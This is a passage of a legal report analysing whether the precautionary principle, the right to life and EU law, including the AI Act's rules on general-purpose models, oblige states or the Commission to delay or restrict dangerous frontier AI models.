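| ITLOS, 2011 | Prevent damage from seabed mining by sponsored companies | A state may not disregard plausible signs of risk |
| ITLOS, 2024 | Prevent, reduce and control marine pollution | A state must act without scientific certainty |
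| International Court of Justice, 2025 | Prevent significant harm to the environment | Plausible signs of risk help to determine how much care a state must take |

The ICJ's wording also suggests a supporting role for precaution. The court held that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm and the duty to co-operate are customary law. It placed precaution in a separate group of "guiding principles", which help judges to interpret and apply the relevant rules. Neither ITLOS opinion treats precaution as settled custom. In 2011 the chamber saw "a trend towards" that status, though Sirinskiene had concluded two years earlier that precaution had already reached it. The full tribunal quoted the chamber's phrase in 2024.

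For AI, then, a claimant needs an existing duty to which precaution can attach. One candidate, older than environmental law, comes from the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, about mines in Albanian waters that damaged British warships. The ICJ held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, points out that the ICJ deduced its climate duty from general obligations of this kind. A claimant could try to deduce a similar duty for a state that hosts an AI developer. But the claimant would have difficulty showing that the state acted knowingly, because Albania must have known about the minefield, whereas experts still dispute whether AI threatens extinction at all.

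### Beyond the environment

Druzin and colleagues need precaution to apply outside environmental law, but their evidence that it does is weaker. They cite the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants, which are chemicals that spread and accumulate in the environment, and the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms. The latter concerns a new technology, but it is part of an environmental treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity. They also cite the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, under which a member "may provisionally adopt" measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but this wording permits members to act without requiring them to.

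The WTO's Appellate Body addressed this issue in 1998 in *Hormones*, the dispute over the European ban on hormone-treated beef. It observed that precaution, "at least outside the field of international environmental law, still awaits authoritative formulation". It also held that precaution does not release judges from the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation unless the treaty clearly says so. The ITLOS and ICJ opinions have overtaken much of what the *Biotech* panel wrote, but they barely affect this part of *Hormones* because they concern environmental harm.

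The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst took a similar view in 2007, writing that in general international law the reach of the principle "is restricted to the environment". Druzin and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. In another footnote, they cite the same article as authority that precaution imposes a duty, since Trouwborst writes that action against serious or irreversible harm to the environment "must be taken" despite uncertainty. They accept his view that precaution is mandatory but reject his limit on where it applies. They can reasonably do so, but they then need separate authority for a duty outside the environmental field.

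Most of the authorities that Druzin and colleagues cite support either a duty to take precautions or the use of precaution in health policy, but not both. The judges who found a duty were ruling on the environment, and the WTO rulings on health mostly concern what a government is allowed to do. In *Asbestos*, for example, the Appellate Body held in 2001 that a state may in good faith base its health policy on the views of a respected minority of scientists.

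*Artegodan* is unusually useful to proponents of this argument because the court used the language of duty and applied it to health. They also cite later EU cases, including *Pillbox 38*, a 2016 judgment on electronic cigarettes, but all of these decisions are about EU law.

Druzin and colleagues also defend the extension by arguing that environmental law was always partly about people. The Stockholm Declaration of 1972 mentions the "man-made" environment and the right to life, and the Rio Declaration puts human beings at its centre. Concern for people explains why states protect the environment, but it does not show that they agreed to apply the same rules to every threat to people. The reasoning in *Artegodan* had a similar gap, which the court filled with other treaty provisions on health. In international law, the right to life would have to fill that gap.

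### Whether extinction is a specific risk

In footnote 121, Druzin and colleagues quote paragraph 184 of *Artegodan* as requiring authorities "to take appropriate measures to prevent potential risks". The judgment refers to "specific potential risks". The unmarked omission may be a copying error, but it makes the duty look wider than it is.

The natural reading of "specific" is that the authority must be able to name the harm and connect it to the product or activity under review. This fits the court's refusal to treat the committee's inability to rule out heart-valve disorders as evidence of a risk. "Specific" cannot mean proven, because the risk is still only potential.

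Much of the case for extinction risk in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* is that the danger has not been ruled out. Druzin and colleagues report that most of the experts who warn of the danger do not call it highly probable, but contend that the risk is unclear "and so cannot be discounted". Druzin and colleagues also argue that there is no guarantee people could switch off a runaway system. They class extinction by AI as a risk whose existence scientists dispute, rather than an accepted risk of unknown likelihood. If the duty to prevent specific potential risks did not include the word "specific", it could cover any danger that nobody has ruled out, and almost every new technology poses such a danger.

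With the word restored, a claimant would have to say which model or ability creates the danger and how people would die. A test in which a named model gives a novice working instructions for making a pathogen could meet this requirement more easily than a warning that some future superintelligence might pursue goals hostile to humans, because the test identifies the model, the ability and the route to harm. A claim based on the test would be stronger in law, even though it might involve thousands of deaths rather than the end of humanity. Whether the existing evidence is good enough is a separate question.

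Druzin and colleagues could reply that international law requires a weaker link to a particular product than *Artegodan* does. The ICJ accepted that many activities can together create a risk of significant harm, even if any one state's share is hard to identify. By extension, a competitive race among AI developers might create a danger even if no single model does. The ICJ also held that the required care rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm, and extinction is the most serious harm possible.

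The reply has some force, but the ICJ had much firmer evidence than exists for AI today. It described the risk of significant harm to the climate system as "indisputably established", relying on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The island states' plea of 1991 is a closer parallel to AI today. Governments responded to the climate threat by negotiating a convention, adopted in 1992, that included a precautionary clause. The ICJ and ITLOS opinions came more than thirty years later, when the judges could rely on both treaty law and scientific consensus.

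### The right to life

The right to life is the most promising part of the argument because it supplies an existing duty and does not depend on environmental law. The ICJ stated in its climate opinion that human rights "are not limited to specific fields of activity" and that they can require states to regulate private actors. The main global treaty protecting this right is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The United States is a party, but China has signed the treaty without ratifying it. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life is also customary law and so binds every state.

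How early a state must act is less clear. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to a person's life. An uncertain risk from a future AI model would probably fail that test. The same court has required more of states when an activity is dangerous. In cases about a waste tip and a reservoir, it held that states must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of such sites. Druzin and colleagues would class AI development as a dangerous activity.

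The comparison is reasonable, but the dangers in those cases were familiar. In the waste-tip case, *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), scientists already knew that methane can explode, and an expert report had warned the authorities about an explosion before one killed 39 people.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, uses broader language. In General Comment No. 36, its guide to the right to life, the Committee wrote that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and can violate the right even if nobody dies. Druzin and colleagues also cite *Daniel Billy v Australia* (2022), in which the Committee considered a threat from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The outcome gives their argument less support, because the Committee found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to their culture and to private and family life but did not find a violation of the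 right to life.

Human rights bodies, too, have usually been discussing the environment when they mention precaution by name. The Committee endorsed it in a paragraph on environmental degradation and climate change, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights did so in an advisory opinion on environmental damage. In *Tătar v Romania* (2009), the European Court drew on the precautionary principle when it found that Romania had failed to assess certain industrial risks seriously and to inform the public. The judgment was binding and went against a state that had done too little, so in one respect it is a better precedent than *Artegodan*. But Romania had violated the right to private and family life. Druzin and colleagues note this when they first discuss the case, though they later also cite it among authorities on the right to life.

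*Tătar* suggests a modest version of the duty that is easier to defend. A state would have to investigate a grave and plausible danger from AI, tell the public what it found, and have some system for supervising developers. The ICJ likewise held that due diligence requires states to "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to assess a risk of environmental harm. Under this version, a government that hosted frontier developers would be in a weak position if it made no attempt to examine catastrophic risks, and in a much stronger one if it had examined them and decided to allow a release.

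Judges are also reluctant to tell governments exactly how much protection to provide. The Dutch Supreme Court did so in *Urgenda* (2019), holding that the Netherlands had to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 25 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020. Mayer reports that few courts have followed it, mostly because they think setting such targets exceeds a court's role or its capacity to weigh competing policies. He reads the ICJ as hinting at a different method, in which judges look for several signs that a state is making a serious effort and treat repeated failures as evidence that it is not. For AI, such signs might include a national risk assessment, testing requirements and the power to stop a dangerous release. A court could use this method to find that a government that does nothing has failed in its duty, but could rarely use it to find that a particular model had to be delayed.

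The right to life places no direct obligation on AI companies, as Druzin and colleagues concede. The state has to regulate them, whether they are public or private. It is also uncertain how far a state's human rights duties extend to people abroad, and the ICJ left the details open in its climate opinion. This uncertainty matters less for extinction than for smaller disasters. If AI threatened everyone, the developer's state would be failing to protect its own population, and a claimant there would not need to rely on duties to foreigners.

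### Who has to prove that a model is safe

Druzin and colleagues want developers to carry the burden of proof because developers hold most of the relevant information. Judge Weeramantry of the ICJ made the same point about French nuclear tests in 1995, but in a dissent. The other authorities the paper cites are also limited. The UN General Assembly's World Charter for Nature (1982) says that where people do not fully understand the potential adverse effects, "the activities should not proceed", but it is a non-binding resolution. A 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic required states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea to report studies showing that this would not be hazardous, but it did so in an express provision about those wastes.

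In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over mills on a shared river, the ICJ accepted that a precautionary approach may be relevant to interpreting the treaty between the two countries, but not that it "operates as a reversal of the burden of proof". The following year, the ITLOS chamber quoted the remark about interpretation as support for a trend towards making the approach customary international law, and left out the part about the burden. Druzin and colleagues quote both parts. They admit that the reversal "has not yet received sufficient international support" and present it as a theoretical possibility.

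*Pulp Mills* concerns what a state must prove in court. Under *Pulp Mills*, precaution does not automatically reverse the burden of proof, so a claimant could not ask a judge to presume that a model is dangerous until the developer proves otherwise. *Artegodan* does not support that presumption either, because the court held that an authority may act on reasonable doubts without any reversal of the burden. *Pulp Mills* does not prevent a legislature from making AI companies prove safety before release, as legislatures already do for medicines.

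### What states have done about AI

Many of these gaps would matter less if states already restricted dangerous AI and said that the law required them to, because their conduct would then be evidence of a new rule of customary international law. Officials have expressed alarm. Oliver Dowden, then the British deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly in 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". But he was describing a political priority, and his remark does not show that Britain thought it was legally obliged to act.

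The legislative record offers even weaker support. Druzin and colleagues complain that governments have mostly addressed narrower problems, such as privacy, discrimination and consumer safety. They note that President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI and that California's governor vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced models. If the danger is real, this is good evidence that regulation is inadequate, but it is poor evidence that states believe they have a duty to regulate.

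The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is perhaps the most helpful example for this argument. It is the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI, and it requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party still decides for itself whether to impose one. The convention also does not specifically address extinction, as Druzin and colleagues point out.

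Summit diplomacy has not gone much further. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the United States, China and 26 other countries agreed to co-operate on AI, and China's representative called AI technologies "uncertain, unexplainable", as Druzin and colleagues note. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a joint statement on AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined.

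An agreement to co-operate is not a general practice of restricting AI. The American refusal in Paris further weakens the case for a customary rule, because the ICJ held in 1969 that the practice behind a new custom should include that of states whose interests are specially affected, and many leading frontier developers are American. Neither summit produced a binding commitment, so even universal support would have been weak evidence of what states think the law requires.

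Druzin and colleagues also cite UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who in January 2024 urged world leaders at Davos to adopt a governance model for the "existential threat" from runaway AI development. His appeal is evidence of urgency, but the Secretary-General does not make law for states, and he was asking them for something they had not yet agreed to. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, describe existing diplomacy on such risks as slow and fragmented, and attribute this partly to geopolitical competition and low trust.

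This record is strong evidence against a new customary duty to restrict frontier AI. It weakens the argument from the right to life less, because states accepted that obligation long before frontier models existed, and a treaty can apply to dangers its drafters did not foresee. But judges deciding what the right requires for AI would probably look at how states have understood it, and they would find few governments that treat withholding a model as a legal obligation.

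## The argument that precaution permits action but seldom compels it

The EU cases that Druzin and colleagues cite as authority for a duty also support a much less demanding reading, in which precaution mostly protects authorities that have chosen to act. A regulator that restricts a product on incomplete evidence can rely on the principle in court, but one that leaves the product unrestricted faces little legal risk under it.

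Leonelli, in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* (2021), borrows the terms "shield" and "sword" from the legal scholars Joanne Scott and Ellen Vos. An authority uses precaution as a shield when it defends a restriction that somebody thinks excessive, while a claimant uses it as a sword to attack a decision as too lax. Most of the EU cases concern restrictions, and the courts usually uphold them.

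The only definition of the precautionary principle in EU legislation also fits the permissive reading. Under Article 7(1) of the 2002 General Food Law, authorities "may" adopt provisional measures if an assessment identifies a possible harm to health but the science remains uncertain.

### The ban on British beef

On 20 March 1996, the scientists who advised the British government on BSE, or "mad cow disease", reported ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in people under 42. They had no direct evidence of a link with BSE but called it "the most likely explanation". Two days later, the EU's veterinary committee concluded that the available data could not prove that BSE passes to humans. On 27 March the Commission banned British exports of live cattle, beef and many other cattle products to the rest of the EU and to the rest of the world.

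Britain challenged the ban before the European Court of Justice in *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998). It argued that existing controls had dealt with the danger and that the Commission could have chosen a milder measure, such as an EU-wide ban on the tissues most likely to carry the infection. The court upheld the ban. The word "may" in the passage that *Artegodan* cited four years later comes from paragraph 99 of the judgment.

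As Ferri points out, the judges did not name the precautionary principle. They supported paragraph 99 with the treaty's article on the environment, which by then included precaution, but the principles they took from it were preventive action and the integration of environmental requirements into other policies.

The ban on bull semen shows how much freedom the Commission had. According to Britain, the veterinary committee had already concluded that semen posed no risk, and the Commission later lifted this part of the ban. But the Court of Justice upheld it because, at the time of the decision, nobody had definitively ruled out transmission from parent to offspring. In *Artegodan*, by contrast, the medicines committee's inability to rule out heart-valve disorders did not count as evidence of a risk. The cases probably differ because the beef ban was a temporary emergency measure, taken a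 week after scientists had linked the cattle disease to human deaths.

The wording of the two veterinary directives behind the beef ban is awkward for the permissive reading. They say the Commission "shall adopt the necessary measures" when a disease seriously threatens animals or people, which is the language of duty. The court nevertheless had to treat the provisions only as a source of power. If the Commission had done nothing, another member state could have relied on the word "shall", but it would have had to show that some measure was "necessary", and the directives largely left that judgment to the Commission.

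### The choice of a level of protection

Authorities have so much freedom because, as the Court of First Instance held in paragraph 186 of *Artegodan*, they largely choose the level of protection themselves. According to Leonelli, they must also judge how much uncertainty there is and whether the uncertain risk is too high for the chosen level. A regulator can therefore decline to act for several reasons, each hard to challenge.

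EU judges respected this choice before they had named the principle. In a 1981 case that Ferri describes, the Court of Justice accepted a Dutch ban on an antibiotic used to preserve cheese, although research had not clearly shown whether it endangered health. In *Melkunie* (1984), the court let a state limit micro-organisms in milk products strictly enough to protect unusually sensitive consumers. There were no common European rules on either subject, so each state could decide how well to protect its own people, and a government could also have chosen to allow the antibiotic.

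This makes judicial review light. A judge can't call a risk too high without a level to compare it with, and the authority sets that level. The science may also be too complex for a court to assess afresh. EU judges therefore look for little more than a manifest error. In the beef case, they asked whether the ban was "manifestly inappropriate", not whether it was the best response.

Suppose two authorities, each with the power to stop an AI model's release, receive the same ambiguous test results. One orders a three-month delay, and the other allows the release and monitors the model. By analogy with these cases, both decisions could be lawful. The first authority could cite precaution in its defence. The second would need to show only that it had examined the evidence properly and accepted a risk the law allowed.

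Leonelli thinks this treats discretion too much as an end in itself. The EU gives political bodies, rather than technical experts, the final say over uncertain risks because somebody has to judge which risks society should accept. The discretion exists partly for the sake of precaution, so precaution should also limit it. When a claimant attacks a decision as too lax, Leonelli would have the court ask whether the authority complied with the precautionary principle, instead of applying the ordinary manifest-error test.

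That objection is good in theory, but Leonelli acknowledges that it leaves judges with a practical problem. As long as the science is uncertain, a claimant can argue that almost any measure short of a ban allows too much risk. The evidence also tends to favour companies that challenge restrictions, because they can cite the findings of studies, while a claimant who wants more protection often has to rely on gaps in the research.

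Still, there are few judgments against lax authorities partly because of who sues. Companies that lose a market have an obvious reason to go to court, while people whom a restriction might have protected often don't know it, so EU judges have had relatively few opportunities to condemn an authority for doing too little.

### Cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea

The judges took one of those opportunities in a dispute over cockle fishing. In 1999 and 2000, the Dutch government licensed a fishing cooperative to collect cockles by machine in the Wadden Sea, a protected area for birds. Two conservation associations objected that the machines permanently damaged the seabed and took food from oystercatchers and eider ducks. Most of the available studies did not clearly show significant harm. Dutch policy gave nature the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt was "obvious".

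The associations sued in the Dutch Council of State, which asked the European Court of Justice how to interpret Article 6(3) of the Habitats Directive, the EU's main law on protected natural sites. The Court answered in *Waddenvereniging and Vogelbeschermingsvereniging* (2004), usually known as *Waddenzee*.

Article 6(3) works in two stages. An authority must assess any project likely to have a significant effect on a protected site, and may approve the project "only after having ascertained" that it will not harm the site's integrity. The court relied on precaution at both stages. The authority must carry out an assessment unless objective information rules out a significant effect. After the assessment, it must refuse approval unless "no reasonable scientific doubt remains" about the absence of harm.

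The Council of State had asked whether the absence of obvious doubt was enough, or whether there had to be no doubt at all. The court's standard lies between the two, though much closer to the second. It makes scientific uncertainty a ground for finding an approval unlawful, though it doesn't require absolute certainty. This is a precautionary duty, and it left the Dutch government very little of the freedom the Commission had in the beef case.

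The fishermen could not rely on having fished there for years, because each annual licence involved a fresh assessment and counted as a new project. If a statute required approval in similar terms for each new AI model, a developer could hardly obtain it by pointing to the previous model's good record.

However, the duty came from the directive. The Court of Justice said that the test for approval in Article 6(3) "integrates the precautionary principle", so the legislature had already built precaution into the text. The article itself required the Dutch government to refuse some projects, and the principle helped the judges decide how much doubt was enough for refusal.

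The legislature also provided an exception in Article 6(4), which lets a state approve a project despite a negative assessment if there is no alternative and the project serves "imperative reasons of overriding public interest". These reasons can be social or economic, but fewer are acceptable if the site contains a priority habitat or species. The state must then compensate for the damage to the network of protected sites. Even here, a government could put other interests first if it did so openly and met these conditions.

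### The approval of paraquat

The weedkiller paraquat had been on the market for some 60 years. Thirteen countries had banned it, including Sweden, Denmark, Austria and Finland. In December 2003 the Commission nevertheless added it to the EU's list of permitted pesticide ingredients, with conditions. Sweden sued, supported by the other three, and the Court of First Instance (2007) annulled the approval.

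The relevant statute, Directive 91/414, allowed a substance onto the list only if normal use could be expected to cause no harm to human or animal health. According to IEEP's *Court of First Instance Quashes Commission Directive on Paraquat* (2007), a briefing from an environmental policy institute, the court read the directive together with the treaty's precaution clause. It concluded that serious evidence of a reasonable doubt about a substance's safety should, in principle, keep the substance off the list, even without scientific certainty.

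Some of the Commission's mistakes were procedural. Its assessment report found no indication that paraquat was toxic to the nervous system, but had not examined the literature on a possible link with Parkinson's disease. The manufacturer that applied for the listing had never raised the subject. The Commission also relied on a French study of workers who apply paraquat without putting it through the required assessment.

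The approval also had substantive problems. In a Guatemalan study, one worker who used paraquat under the proposed conditions had an exposure of 118 per cent of the acceptable level. The rules prohibited any exposure above that level, so the approval did not adequately protect human health. The French study advised against some uses with backpack equipment, and the court took this as a serious indication that such uses might not be safe.

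On animals, the Commission said it had considered 14 uses of paraquat. But for hares it had examined only use on stubble fields, and for bird embryos only use on alfalfa in autumn and winter. It gave no reason for leaving out the other 12 uses. It also didn't have enough evidence that its measures to protect hares would work.

Leonelli describes the case as the only successful action of its kind and interprets the court's approach as a "quantitative threshold" one. The judges looked for a limit that the authority had overstepped instead of deciding for themselves whether society should accept an uncertain risk. The Guatemalan worker is a clear example because the acceptable level of exposure was a number. The French study fits less well because the court relied on the researchers' advice, not on a measurement above the limit. It seems judges will sometimes act on a reasonable doubt without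 a number, at least if the statute already makes safety a condition of approval.

The court also took paraquat off the market without ordering anyone to ban it, by annulling the approval that products containing paraquat needed. According to PAN Europe, a network that campaigns against pesticides, the annulment revoked the authorisation, although member states could allow a grace period for existing stocks.

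### A challenge to the pesticide law itself

Sweden had challenged the approval of a single substance, but in *Blaise* (2019) the Court of Justice considered whether the legislation on approvals was itself precautionary enough. Mathieu Blaise and other French activists faced criminal charges for damaging containers of weedkiller that contained glyphosate. Scientists dispute whether glyphosate is linked to cancer. The criminal court asked the Court of Justice whether Regulation 1107/2009, which had replaced the directive in the paraquat case, complied with the precautionary principle.

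The doubts were partly about who does the testing, since under the regulation companies that want approval supply the safety studies on their own products. The French court also asked whether the rules took enough account of the combined effects of several substances and of the long-term toxicity of the finished product.

The regulation refers to precaution, but the Court of Justice had to decide whether the legislature had done enough to comply with the precautionary principle. The Court accepted that the legislature must comply with the principle when it writes such rules. It looked only for a manifest error, because the legislature had to balance several aims in a complex field. It found nothing that made the regulation invalid.

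Leonelli argues that the more important problems in *Blaise* concerned how authorities applied the regulation. A claimant cannot fix those problems by challenging the law itself, since a sound law remains valid even if officials apply it badly. If an AI statute required developers to test their models properly and a regulator accepted poor tests, a challenge to the regulator's decision would have a better chance than a challenge to the statute.

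### Has the principle ever created a duty by itself?

The judges in *Waddenzee* and the paraquat case applied statutes that made safety a condition of approval, and those in *Artegodan* applied one that required authorities to withdraw harmful or ineffective medicines. These cases suggest the hypothesis that every firm duty to restrict something has come from a specific statute that judges read in light of precaution, rather than from the principle alone.

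A later judgment directly supports the hypothesis. In *France v Commission* (2011), France argued that the Commission had relaxed the rules on brain diseases in sheep and goats too far. The General Court repeated the *Artegodan* definition of precaution but added, in the passage Leonelli quotes, that the requirement to act applies "in the particular context of the exercise of the powers conferred on them". France lost, and its appeal failed in 2013.

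The added words significantly limit the duty. They suggest that an authority must respect precaution when it uses its powers, but that the principle does not give it new ones. The result in *Artegodan* supports this reading, since the Commission lost mainly because it lacked the power to act.

A specific statute can also narrow what precaution allows. Ferri discusses *Fidenato* (2017), which concerned an Italian ban on growing a genetically modified maize that the EU had authorised. The EU legislation allowed emergency measures only if it was "evident" that the product was likely to pose a serious risk. The Court of Justice held that a member state could not rely on the general precautionary principle to avoid that condition. If the principle cannot extend a government's power beyond the terms of a specific statute, it is hard to see how it could impose a duty beyond them.

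*Blaise* is the hardest case for the hypothesis. The legislature had to comply with precaution even though no ordinary statute required this, so the obligation came from the treaties and the general principle. But the legislature had already decided to regulate pesticides. The court was reviewing the content of existing rules, and nobody had asked it to make the legislature regulate a previously unregulated subject. The hypothesis therefore needs a small correction, because precaution can bind an institution directly when it legislates. But these cases contain no example of the principle alone forcing an institution to start regulating or to stop a particular product.

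The principle still matters to how courts read the statutes. Article 6(3) of the Habitats Directive doesn't mention reasonable scientific doubt, and a court less concerned with precaution might have accepted the Dutch test of obvious doubt. Precaution can also bring a new technology within an old statute. In *Confédération Paysanne* (2018), which Leonelli counts among the sword cases, the Court of Justice relied partly on precaution to give a narrow reading to an exemption for certain ways of producing mutations in plants. As a result, crops made with newer gene-editing techniques needed approval. A claimant in an AI case might get further with a broadly worded statute, or an exemption whose scope is unclear, than with the general principle.

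A judgment would refute the hypothesis if it held that an authority broke EU law by failing to restrict a product that no legislation obliged it to assess, approve or control. The judges would have to base that result on precaution as a general principle, and the principle would have to be necessary to it. A passing remark about a duty would not be enough, nor would another judgment like *Waddenzee*.

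If a court struck down a whole statute for being too lax, that would only partly refute the hypothesis. It would show that precaution can firmly limit what legislators do. But if the statute was the only law on the subject, annulling it would leave even less protection until the legislature replaced it. Claimants who want a dangerous product off the market usually need to challenge a permission or an exemption.

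The hypothesis has held so far, but few cases have tested it. Leonelli found one successful action against an insufficiently protective regulatory decision. Most claimants sensibly rely on the most specific provision they can find, so courts have had little reason to say what they would do without one. The case law does not rule out a free-standing duty, but a claimant who relied on one would be asking the courts to recognise something new.

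### Where no statute requires approval of AI models

AI models normally need no approval before release, so courts often cannot use the convenient remedy from the paraquat case, which was to annul the approval.

A claimant might try to challenge an authority's announcement that it does not intend to intervene. Britain did something similar in the beef case when it challenged several Commission statements about keeping the ban in place. The Court of Justice refused to review them because they were declarations of intent without legal effect. By extension, a regulator's statement that it sees no need to delay a model probably couldn't be challenged in an action for annulment either. The Commission pointed out that Britain could have brought an action for failure to act instead.

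An action for failure to act requires an existing obligation to act. The AI Act is the obvious source for one, but a power to restrict a model does not automatically create a duty to use that power. On the reasoning in *France v Commission*, a regulator with such a power would have to consider precaution when deciding whether to use it. A regulator that refused even to consider a credible warning would then be easier to challenge than one that examined the warning and decided that the risk was acceptable.

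The paraquat case suggests what a proper examination would involve. If a regulator formally cleared a model after ignoring published evidence of a danger, or after testing only two of its 14 intended uses, a court could find fault with the decision without choosing a level of protection itself. It could do the same if legislation set a measurable limit and a reliable test showed the model exceeded it. A limit a developer had set for itself would be much less useful to a claimant, because no public authority would have chosen it.

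A legislature could change the legal position by requiring approval before release. If the statute required developers to show that no reasonable scientific doubt remained about catastrophic harm, *Waddenzee* would be a close precedent, and many frontier models might fail. If it required a favourable benefit/risk balance, as the law on medicines does, a regulator could approve a model despite some remaining doubt. In either case, the legislature would create the duty, and the courts would use precaution to decide how strictly to apply it.

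## The argument that EU legislation has already settled the matter for AI

The EU already has a statute for AI, the AI Act, and it does not require approval before release. Developers of the most capable models assess and reduce the risks themselves, while the Commission supervises them and can intervene. On this view, a judge who added a general duty to delay dangerous models would replace the lawmakers' scheme with one they could have chosen but did not.

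The case law offers good initial support for this argument. *Fidenato* held Italy to the conditions in EU legislation despite the general precautionary principle, and in *Audiolux*, a company-law case from 2009, the Court of Justice left detailed choices to the legislature. A parliament is also better placed than a court to weigh the harm from releasing a model early against the benefits that might be lost by delaying it.

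A general principle ranks above legislation, so an ordinary statute cannot override it. But under *Blaise*, judges check legislation against the precautionary principle only for manifest errors, and a statute that requires developers to reduce grave risks and lets the Commission remove a model from the market would probably pass that test. A claimant has a better chance on questions the AI Act leaves open, and identifying those requires examining its details.

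### Product rules for AI

Gulotta (2026), in *The European Normative Response to the Data Society*, traces the AI Act to the method the EU uses for ordinary products. Legislation sets the essential requirements, standards bodies work out the technical details, companies check their own products before sale, and authorities mostly step in afterwards. The Act is therefore based on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules to support the internal market, and on Article 16, which concerns personal data.

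Neither article belongs to the treaty's environment title, so the Act is not environmental policy and Article 191(2) does not govern it directly. However, Article 114(3) requires the Commission to start from a high level of protection when it proposes market rules that concern health or safety, and Article 1 of the Act provides for a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. In *Artegodan* the court used provisions of this kind to apply the precautionary principle beyond environmental policy. A court could do the same here, though it would have to give weight to the Act's other aims, including innovation and the free movement of AI products.

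Article 5 contains the Act's outright bans. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the statute, lists nine banned practices, among them social scoring, harmful manipulation, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The ninth, which lawmakers added in 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. All nine concern particular practices, and none concerns a general-purpose model that could help somebody make a weapon. Because lawmakers were evidently able to ban things when they wanted to, this omission is among the better evidence that they chose not to ban dangerous models as such.

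The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 51, such a model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The definition of systemic risk covers "reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security" and society as a whole, so the rules can apply before any harm occurs. Vargas and De Gregorio count the threshold, along with the bans, among the Act's precautionary elements. That seems right, since developers take on extra obligations because of the size of a training run, before anyone has found a dangerous ability in the model.

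Article 55 sets out those obligations. The provider, which is the Act's word for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
- track and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

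A company must notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold, but Article 55 does not require the company to get approval before releasing it. A claimant therefore has no approval to challenge, unlike the claimants in *Waddenzee* and the paraquat case.

The Act is also less explicit about models than about high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or controls part of a power grid. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce the remaining risk until it is "acceptable". Safety engineers have long used a similar idea, under which a company must keep reducing a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. One can therefore read the Act as reconciling precaution with proportionality, with bans for intolerable practices, strict controls for dangerous ones and few or no obligations for the rest. This reading fits high-risk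 systems well but frontier models less well, because Article 55 requires mitigation without saying how much risk may remain or what should happen if mitigation fails.

### The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models and requires it to entrust that work to the AI Office, which is one of its departments. National authorities may ask the Commission to act when they need its help.

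Its powers go up in steps. The European Commission's *Article 91*, an annotated copy of the provision, describes the first step, a request for documents and information. Under Article 92 the AI Office may then evaluate the model itself, either because the company's information is insufficient or in order to investigate a systemic risk. The last step is in the European Commission's *Article 93*, which allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider:

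- comply with its obligations under Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and representation in the EU;
- implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
- restrict the availability of the model on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

A provider that refuses a request risks a fine. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The power covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

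It is unclear when the Commission may use the third power. The second requires an evaluation and a serious concern, but the third has no condition beyond the opening words. A recital to the Act, in the unofficial copy at Springlex (2024), describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as ways of enforcing the provider's obligations. If that is their only purpose, the Commission must find a breach first.

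The choice between the two readings would often make no difference, because a company that releases a model with a grave and unreduced risk has probably failed to mitigate it and so has broken Article 55. The choice matters when a company has done everything current methods allow and its model is still dangerous. The Commission could then have the model withdrawn on the wider reading, but might have no power to do so on the narrower one. *Artegodan* gives reason to doubt that judges would stretch the text because the danger is serious. The wording of the article supports the wider reading, however, and a recital cannot override an article.

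Timing is a second difficulty. The company in the example at the start of the report plans to release its model next month. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But a company can only withdraw or recall a model it has already released, and a developer might argue that it is not a model's "provider" until it puts the model on the market. The power to "restrict" availability could cover an imminent release, and a court that took precaution seriously would have a good reason to read it that way. If the developer plans to publish the weights, an order issued the day after release would be nearly useless.

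### The law in December 2026

Lawmakers have already revised the Act once. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case. It postponed the rules on high-risk systems, partly because the standards bodies had missed their deadlines, and eased some requirements for certain businesses. It did not postpone the rules on general-purpose models. The table follows the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

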